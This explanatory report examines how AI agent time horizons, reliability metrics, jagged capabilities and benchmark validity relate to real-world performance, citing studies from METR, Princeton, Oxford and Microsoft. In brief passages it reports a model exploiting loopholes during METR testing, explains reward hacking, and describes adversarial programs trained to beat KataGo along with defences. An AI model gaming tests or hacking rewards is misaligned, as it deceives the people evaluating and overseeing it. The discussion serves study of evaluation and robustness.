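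Compounding explains only part of this gap. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual ratio is lower, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. METR's results for an earlier model, GPT-5, also suggest this. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer may therefore gain more by finding out which tasks an agent completes every time than by giving it shorter tasks.

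Many uses require a success rate far above 80%. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of three to four minutes. METR publishes no such figure, and there are good reasons not to trust this one. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so METR's curve is least appropriate in this range.

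Faulty tasks generally make high reliability hard to measure. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 families after checking them for ambiguous pictures, wrong answers and similar defects. An earlier audit of *τ-bench* found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When a system fails 20% of the time, a few bad tasks hardly matter, but when it fails 1% of the time, they may account for most of its apparent failures.

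Cheating distorts the results in the other direction. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited loopholes on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number a sound measurement.

These tasks are now largely too easy for the newest models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length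 is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The speed of growth is better established than the lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3.

### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Longer tasks don't necessarily mean steadier agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The researchers, at Princeton University, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics:

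| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs produce the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost |
| Robustness | How far performance drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

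They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, which involves web research and handling files, and on the part of *τ-bench* that remained after the audit. Each agent attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA.

Agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Similarly, new versions of easy questions exposed errors that repeating the questions did not. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

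The flat trend in consistency partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues define it. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in four runs out of five, its consistency score drops from 1 to 0.36, even though its pass^k score rises and almost any user would prefer the new version. The definition separates reliability from ability, as the researchers intended, but it also means that agents can become much more useful without scoring higher on consistency.

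Models have improved rapidly on the stricter measure, at least for single questions. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 54.2% of families without an error, and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol completed 86.9%. The Princeton study stopped at older models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the latest agents may also be more consistent than its results suggest. But at least one current agent still often fails to repeat its successes. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times.

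An agent's side effects matter as well as its result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test with 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each. An attempt succeeds only if the company's database ends up exactly as it should, with no additional changes, so an agent that books the right flight but also cancels someone else's fails. This rule still treats all failures alike, whereas *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) stresses that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have an excellent average.

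How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. If the agent could identify the tasks it fails, a person could check only those. Recent models are better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate. On the GAIA benchmark, however, they are not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse at it than their predecessors.

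## Why ability does not carry over to similar tasks

A model that answers three versions of an easy question correctly and gets the fourth wrong must have most of what the task requires. Researchers have proposed several reasons for such failures: gaps in the training data, training that favours what a computer can check, misleading cues, weak vision, and information that nobody has written down. One failure can have several of these causes. It is usually hard to tell which ones apply to a large model, because nobody can look through all of its training data, but this is much easier with a small model.

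### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

Bhatia trained a model on a million examples of the 15 puzzle. He generated random starting boards, had a conventional program solve each one, and wrote out each starting board followed by the moves.

He then tested the model on 3,000 new random boards. It solved 2,998 of them, and in 2,996 of those cases it made exactly the moves the conventional program would have made. The model can't have simply memorized the solutions, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible arrangements and the training set covered about one in ten million of them.

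But the model fails on a board that is one move away from the solution. It makes a few moves and then tries to slide a tile that cannot move. It also fails on a board that is already solved, where it should end the game. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so checking its confidence would not have revealed these errors.

The model fails on easy boards because Bhatia chose the boards by shuffling the tiles, which almost never leaves them nearly in order. Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million takes 20 or fewer, so a million random boards would probably contain none that easy. Bhatia points out that human learners, by contrast, can usually solve the easy boards first.

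Every training solution passes through a nearly solved board just before the end, so the model had learned from a million final moves. But it had met these boards only after a long series of moves, and almost certainly never written out at the start. Its ability to finish a puzzle did not carry over to puzzles that began with a nearly solved board.

### Gaps in the training data

Someone who knows about this gap could probably close it by adding easy boards to the training set. The gaps in a large language model's training text are much harder to list, but they seem to have similar effects. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested how well models judge grammar in sentences with common words and with very rare ones. For one passive construction, six models averaged 91.4% with common words and 76.2% with the rarest.

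That was among the largest drops. The size of a drop can depend on how the researchers test the models. For another construction, accuracy fell by 14.4 percentage points when the models had to answer yes or no, but by only 2.7 when the researchers looked at the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. The researchers caution that some rare words fit a construction less naturally, so they do not attribute the drop entirely to a loss of grammatical knowledge.

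*WUGNECTIVES* (2025), which tests what models can infer about unfamiliar things from connecting words such as "because", found no significant correlation between frequency and performance. Larger models were not clearly better either, although there was preliminary evidence that training for step-by-step reasoning helped.

Common material in the training text can also cause errors by crowding out rarer answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this mathematically, using the frequency of pairings in the training text to set the starting odds. Suppose one pairing occurs a thousand times and another ten times, so the starting odds favour the common one by 100 to 1. If the details in a user's question favour the rare one by 20 to 1, the combined odds still favour the common one by 5 to 1. Favouring the common pairing is sensible for typical text, but it fails people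 whose cases are unusual, such as a patient with a rare disease whose symptoms resemble those of a common one.

### Training on what a computer can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes highly scored attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the score can be as simple as the one given in *Writing-Zero* (2025):

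R = 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, and −1 otherwise

A computer can easily apply this rule millions of times. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports that the method has led to large gains in mathematics and coding, but that fixed rules do not extend to complex tasks.

For tasks such as writing, developers usually train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. The model being trained can then learn to raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. *Writing-Zero* trains a judge that sets its own principles, criticises two texts and picks the better one, to try to make the score more dependable. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, published in November 2026, is a more recent attempt to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without automatic checks.

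Some tasks that are hard to score are not intellectually difficult. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of arranging a child's summer from a mix of day camps and week-long camps, with reviews to compare and friends to consider. With business strategy, it can also take years to find out whether a decision was good.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) complicates this explanation, which predicts that gains should stay largely within the areas where checks exist. The researchers trained copies of one model on different kinds of prompts with different kinds of scores, and every copy improved on every mathematics and coding benchmark. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the original model scored 71.6%. Training on mathematics with checked answers raised this to 79.8%, and training on chat prompts, which had no correct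 answers to compare against, raised it to 79.2%. Both kinds of training also reduced mistakes in reasoning, so the gains did not come only from better formatting. Training on mathematics had a small advantage only on the hardest competition problems.

If most of the gain carries over in this way, automatic checks can't be the whole reason for the unevenness. However, the original model scored only 7.7% on AIME problems, far below current systems, and the first gains from reinforcement learning may be the most general. Evidence from stronger models suggests that less carries over. For example, Anthropic's focus on coding did not at first make its models exceptional at mathematics.

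### Shortcuts

A system can also get the right answers by relying on a superficial cue that accompanies them instead of on whatever makes them right. This is called shortcut learning. The system does well as long as the test resembles the training data, because the cue is still there.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) deliberately created a shortcut. It trained an agent that could search the web or run code, and added an irrelevant tag to some of the factual questions, for which searching is useful. It then put the same tag on mathematics problems, for which searching is not useful. The agent had learned to search partly because of the tag, and one tag raised the measure of unnecessary searches by 39.2 points on simple arithmetic problems and by 19.9 points on harder mathematics.

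In the reverse experiment, the researchers put code-related tags on mathematics problems during training. The data were just as unbalanced, but the agent later ran hardly any extra code on factual questions. A misleading cue in the training data therefore doesn't always produce a shortcut, which makes it hard to predict a system's shortcuts from its data alone.

Models also use shortcuts that nobody planted. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by de Leeuw and colleagues, who tested language models on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. The models relied on learned associations instead of reasoning abstractly.

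Checking a system's confidence may not reveal the problem. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) explains that many programs designed to detect unfamiliar inputs fail when a strong cue is present, because the model remains highly confident in its wrong answer. A better test is to remove the cue or reverse it, as the researchers did with the tags, but someone must first guess what the cue is.

### The Go program with a blind spot

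In the board game Go, players capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them with their own. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, had learned mainly by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

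The first adversary took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to pass when the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule about passing to block this method and repeated the attack.

The next adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo apparently did not detect as a threat in time. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet it played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned to use its strategy, without help from a computer, against several superhuman programs.

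*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The table shows how often the best new attack won when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training games | 56% |
| The researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and training the defender | 42% |
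| The researchers trained a new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A newly trained attacker beat the program that had been through nine rounds in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training against a known attack also worked well. The original adversary won no games against the version of KataGo trained on ring positions, but after Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, it found a variant that won. To a person, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but the program had learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

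KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges the safety of a group from small patches of the board, a method that fails for large rings. The third defence used a different type of network and had the same weakness, which counts against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents gains little from exploring strategies like this one. If so, the gap resembles the one in Bhatia's puzzles, except that KataGo generated its own training data.

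### Weak vision, missing context and unnoticed mistakes

Models' errors with pictures are the least well explained. In Toner's example, the leading models of late 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with mathematics, which suggests that models often fail to get the information they need from the picture. Gaps in the training data may contribute, because captions on the web usually name what is in a picture but seldom give the number of objects or their exact positions. This is only a guess, and the design of the part of the network that processes images may matter as much.

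Sometimes a model fails at a task it could do because nobody has given it the information it needs. This is less of a problem in programming, where a model can find almost everything it needs in the code. Toner contrasts programming with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The colleague uses several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date, and has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to call or email. Little of this is written down. A system built to do this work would probably not be much use at another university. More training on general problems would not supply the missing facts, and a benchmark cannot reveal the problem if each question includes all the information needed to answer it.

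*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a different explanation, that current models lack abilities people use to compensate for their other weaknesses. One is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A student who gets a bad mark can work harder or change methods. In the paper's chess example, the coding agent Claude Code had tools and feedback but did not adjust in this way. If this explanation is right, a model that could detect when its approach isn't working could become much more dependable, even if most of its other weaknesses remained. Agents have made limited progress at telling their successes from their failures, which fits this explanation, but the paper's wording shows that its list of missing abilities is partly presumed.

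### Two theories from 2026

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as the spending of a limited budget. Every training step changes the model's parameters slightly, which improves some abilities more than others. Shu and Wei define the share of "energy" that goes to ability i as

Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|

where Cᵢ measures the ability, ∇Cᵢ is the direction of parameter change that would improve it fastest, and g is the direction in which the model's training error rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. The formula therefore gives the ability's share of the total immediate improvement, provided that the step improves every ability or leaves it unchanged, as Shu and Wei assume.

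Shu and Wei's main theorem is that if training distributes this energy unevenly, abilities must improve unevenly by at least a certain amount, apart from corrections that are small when the training steps are small. Their proof has a gap. They show that each ability gains at least a minimum amount per unit of energy, but it doesn't follow that the gains must differ by at least a minimum amount.

Suppose training has two phases. The first puts 1.5 units of energy into coding and 0.5 into planning, and each unit improves the skill it goes into by one point. The second puts 0.25 units into coding and 0.75 into planning, and each unit brings two points. Coding has then received 1.75 units and planning 1.25, but both have improved by two points. The assumptions allow the gain per unit to vary like this, so the theorem does not hold as stated. It does hold if the gain per unit is constant, but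 then it is nearly true by definition, because Shu and Wei define energy by the improvement it brings.

Shu and Wei's second theorem shows that spending more of a fixed budget on one ability lowers the guaranteed minimum gain for the others. It does not show that the others gain less, and Shu and Wei accept that training one ability can help another. A simpler result, which is sound, is that an ability improves slowly if it has little effect on the error that training reduces.

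Shu and Wei ran no experiments, so their five predictions are conjectures. One is that an uneven distribution of energy early in training will predict later unevenness better than model size does. Another is that adding explicit goals for neglected abilities will restore them. Researchers could test these predictions, but they would first have to decide which abilities to count, and the results could depend on that choice.

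*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports experiments on networks of about 40,000 parameters, using an artificial task with exactly known answers. Each input is a board with weights in five slots, and the network must predict what kind of board will come next. The correct prediction depends on whether the total weight in the first slot is low, medium or high, and on whether that total was low or high on the most recent board where it wasn't medium. The totals in the other four slots don't affect the answer.

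After training, a simple statistical tool could read the first slot's total from the network's internal state for 97–98% of boards. It could read the other totals for only 5–10% of boards, down from 24–37% before training. In a related task that required all five totals, all five became readable. Training on a final result thus seems to preserve mainly the intermediate information needed to produce it. A person would see a question about another slot as almost the same task, but the network might have little of the information needed to answer it.

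The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark. But on sequences designed to expose mistakes, they misplaced up to about 25 percentage points of probability, which was worse than ignoring all earlier boards. They also misread the category of some boards, nearly always ones close to the boundaries between low, medium and high. Adding more boundary cases to the training data did not consistently fix this.

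Other experiments kept the training data the same and changed one thing at a time. Some of the networks had also learned to calculate the totals, though not perfectly. When Tsiokos fed these totals into the prediction, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. In another experiment, a component initially calculated the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases. After a single training step aimed only at the prediction, it was right in 393, 5 and 518 of them in three runs.

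Missing training data can't fully explain these results, so uneven ability has at least one other cause in this task. But Tsiokos used one family of tasks and three runs per condition, and 19 of the 42 failures diagnosed on particular sequences remain unexplained. Some networks failed even with perfect totals. Tsiokos leaves others to test the conjecture that large language models behave the same way. If they do, a company that trains a model further for one purpose may damage abilities it isn't measuring.

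### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner expects AI to keep improving and to keep failing at things that look easy. Her reasons include that some work is hard to check, that models can lack context, that some tasks involve adversaries, and that some require physical work. Nobody is trying to mislead a model that a scientist uses in the laboratory, but armies have to expect such attempts, and so does any company whose system deals with strangers on the internet. The results in Go support her point about adversaries, since a program can be far stronger than its opponent on average and still lose to an attack that takes few resources.

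Hands-on experience also matters in jobs that seem purely mental. Toner's husband, a chemist, once had a senior colleague who could have advised him by video call, so giving that advice would count as a task that an AI system could do remotely. But the advice drew on decades of building and repairing equipment. Toner thinks this is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all tasks, and with severe disruption before then. She does not conclude that progress will be slow.

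Others expect general improvement to fill the gaps, until a company can hire an AI system much as it would a remote employee. Toner's clearest example of this view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extends the trend to an automated AI researcher. A related argument is that once AI can do AI research, it can work on whatever AI is still bad at. Toner accepts that these people may be right.

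Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is some evidence that improvement is general. Some notorious weaknesses, such as difficulty reading clocks, have also shrunk quickly, but developers know about these and can work on them directly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also lists studies in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks and in which more computing steps lowered accuracy.

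The argument from automated research depends heavily on whether results can be checked. An AI system doing research has to know whether a change made the model better, which is easiest where automatic checks already exist. Automated research could therefore widen the gap at first. It would narrow the gap if AI also became good at designing trustworthy tests for skills such as planning and judgement. Even then, somebody would have to supply the unwritten facts about a particular workplace.

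New easy questions, written after a model's release and kept from its developer, would be a better test than famous old ones. If each generation of models fails fewer of them, and the worst categories catch up with the best, that would be evidence of general improvement. Toner's view would gain support if testers could find new weaknesses as easily as before, if gains in mathematics and code kept outpacing gains in work that only experts can judge, or if successful attacks stayed easy to find as models improved.

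Toner's argument seems stronger for unwritten context and physical work than for any particular gap in a model's abilities, because developers can often close a gap with training once they know about it. Both sides could be partly right if models come to perform more evenly across tests but their usefulness still varies widely between workplaces.

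## From the test to the place of use

A hospital choosing an AI system usually has to rely on results from someone else's test. The published score may be reproducible and still poorly predict how the system will perform on the wards. The hospital's cases may differ from those in the test, or the test may not measure the ability the hospital needs.

### Different cases and different abilities

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system is trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Let x be an input, such as a scan, and y the correct answer. There is a shift whenever the probability of any pair of x and y in the test, P_test(x, y), differs from its probability in the workplace, P_use(x, y). Some inputs may be more common in use, for example because a clinic's patients are older than those in the test. The same input may also have a different correct answer, as when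 a parliament changes a tax rate and last year's answers become wrong.

An error rate is an average over the cases in the test. Apart from random variation, it will be the same in a workplace where each kind of case is as likely as it was in the test. It may be different in other workplaces, particularly if the system relies on shortcuts.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A multiple-choice medical exam measures whether someone can pick the right answer from a list after reading a tidy summary. If its makers call this diagnostic ability, the score can mislead even about the patients they based the questions on, because a doctor starts with neither the summary nor the list. More questions of the same kind make the score more precise but do not solve this problem.

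Poor validity is a problem for more than advertising. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, describes benchmarks as fundamental tools for evaluating the safety of AI systems as well as their performance.

### How the mix of tasks changes the error rate

Suppose an AI system handles three types of task, from routine to difficult, with error rates of 1%, 5% and 40%. The test consists mostly of routine tasks, but the office that buys the system uses it mostly for difficult ones.

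| Type of task | Error rate | Share in the test | Share in use | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 60% | 20% | −0.40 points |
| Intermediate | 5% | 35% | 30% | −0.25 points |
| Difficult | 40% | 5% | 50% | +18.00 points |
| Overall error rate | | 4.35% | 21.7% | +17.35 points |

The system makes errors five times as often in the office as in the test, although it is no worse at any type of task. The economist Joshua Gans suggests correcting for this. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes weighting the score for each type of task by its share in actual use. Subtracting the test result from the corrected result gives the gap:

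error in use − error in the test = Σᵢ (uᵢ − tᵢ) × eᵢ

Here uᵢ is the share of task type i in use, tᵢ is its share in the test, and eᵢ is the system's error rate on that type.

In the later *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans states that losses in use exceed losses in the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation does most are those the system handles worst. "Most" has to mean most relative to their share of the test. If the office's tasks were 50% routine, 30% intermediate and 20% difficult, its most common tasks would be the ones the system handles best, but the error rate would still be 10%, more than twice the test result. Errors can also be rarer in use than in the test. An office with 80% routine tasks, 20% intermediate ones and no difficult ones would have an error rate of only 1.8%.

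Gans concludes that providers should report performance by task category, so that each organisation can reweight the results for its own use. This requirement seems sensible and inexpensive to meet, but a buyer may not know its mix of tasks until it has used the system for a while. The category that matters most to the buyer may also have the fewest test questions. If it makes up 5% of a 200-question test, it has only ten questions. If the system gets four of those wrong, its true error rate in that category could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%, which would put the office's overall error rate anywhere from about 9% to 37%.

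Reweighting also assumes that the system is as good at each type of task in use as it was in the test. If its error rates in use are e′ᵢ instead of eᵢ, the gap has a second part:

Σᵢ uᵢ × (e′ᵢ − eᵢ)

Someone has to observe the system in use, or in a good imitation of it, to discover this second part, because information about the buyer's mix of tasks won't reveal it, however complete that information is.

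### Gans's bridge

In an earlier paper, Gans argues that tests tend to overstate how reliable a model is, and illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the model can answer correctly, and between pylons it has to guess from the nearest ones. Half the spans are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres.

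In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line and the correct answer changes randomly from one point to the next. The model's uncertainty about a task that lies a distance a into a gap of length L is

a × (L − a) / L

Uncertainty is zero at either end of the gap, highest in the middle and L/6 on average. A benchmark with one question per gap gives short and long gaps equal weight, while a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line lands in long gaps more often. The user's average uncertainty is higher than the benchmark's by a factor of

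1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, this is 1 + (3/5)² = 1.36, which is also 6.8 divided by 5. If the pylons stand at random places, the factor is 2. A system then has to look twice as good as break-even on the benchmark before it breaks even for the people who use it. Managers who adopt it at any lower score will think that they made a sound decision, while their staff find that it does more harm than good. Adding pylons doesn't change this ratio if all the gaps shrink in proportion, so a better model can still disappoint its users relative to its benchmark score.

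The factor of 2 follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. It assumes that the benchmark gives each gap equal weight, but many benchmarks concentrate on weaknesses, as *Humanity's First Exam* does. Users can also learn to avoid the long spans. The later paper's condition is therefore safer to rely on than the claim that tests are generally too optimistic.

### From sepsis alerts to simulated patients

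A well-known example from medicine predates chatbots. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the program against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but in Michigan the figure was 63%.

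At the alert setting that Wong and colleagues examined, the program flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Part of the difference between their results and Epic's may come from how they defined sepsis, since Epic's definition relied on billing codes. If so, the problem is one of construct validity as well as distribution shift. Such gaps are not limited to general-purpose AI, since this program was built only to detect sepsis.

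Current systems do far better on tests of diagnosis, and the tests have improved too. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. According to the Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

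Earlier comparisons with doctors mostly used multiple-choice questions. Dominic King, who heads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters that AI has become very good at getting full marks on these, but that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's test is more valid in this respect because it requires the AI to decide what to find out, which is a large part of diagnosis.

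The test included 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. With textbooks and online references, physicians found it in 36% of cases, compared with 22% without them. A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

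The system's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33 as the cases became more ordinary, mainly because the physicians did better. Medical journals tend to publish puzzling cases because they are unusual, and a general physician would often refer such a patient to a specialist. The study compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, so the physicians' 36% is a poor estimate of how often a hospital would reach the right diagnosis.

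The size of the lead also varies from test to test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study that gave an OpenAI model the medical profiles and histories of emergency patients. The model was right or close to right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, a lead of 12 points. The two studies used different cases and scoring rules, so the difference in leads does not show that one system is better. But a hospital estimating how much an AI system would add to its own doctors' work could reach very different figures depending on which study it used.

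In Microsoft's test, the system got its information from simulated cases, not from patients who might forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. As EconoTimes notes, the results do not show how good treatment would be or whether patients would be healthier. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. This study would show whether the system can get the information it needs from real people. A further study would be needed to show whether its advice improves their health.

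### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study published in 2026 by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the information. The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best of five options, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

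The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model, working alone, named at least one relevant condition and chose the right course of action, and how often it mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

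| Model | Condition, alone | Course of action, alone | Condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The scenarios were the same throughout, so reweighting the test could not have predicted this drop. The entire drop falls under the second part of the gap, the change in performance on the same tasks.

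Roughly 26 points were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. At least 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed conditions of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

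The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another chatbot error was to recommend calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

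The study's drop from about 95% to under 35% may exaggerate the practical harm. An answer counted as correct if it contained one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A sick person most needs to know whether to call an ambulance, and the drop was much smaller for choosing the right course of action. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with under 44.2% for the people using them. The control group did about as well as the people using the models.

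A model's skill at naming the condition was also a poor guide to whether it would give the right advice. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming the condition and the worst at giving the right advice, so a benchmark that tested only medical knowledge would have ranked it first.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the participants' difficulties. They selected 236 questions on the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

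The researchers then ran 300 simulated conversations in which language models played the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. A scenario's difficulty for simulated patients was only weakly related to its difficulty for real people when the task was choosing a course of action, and unrelated when the task was naming conditions. These results are a reason for caution about any test of medical AI that uses simulated patients.

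The participants were not ill. They worked from a written description and were paid £2.25. A person with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff, but may also be frightened. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones.

The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are also old. They date from spring 2024, and the experiment ran from August to October that year. Current chatbots are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing details, so these percentages don't carry over to them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. Their finding that exam questions and simulated patients did not predict real users' results may well still hold for newer models, because it concerns what the tests leave out.

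### Single tasks and whole projects

Tests of paid work show a similar contrast. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. The model receives instructions and any necessary files, and experts in the occupation compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the experts judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

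A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 complete projects from freelance workers, including architectural drawings, video animation and computer games. The typical project took the freelancer more than ten hours, and some took over a hundred. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

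Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither score describes current systems. The scores are still useful for comparing the tests because they date from almost the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat the professionals in roughly 40% of GDPval comparisons but completed fewer than 2% of the freelance projects.

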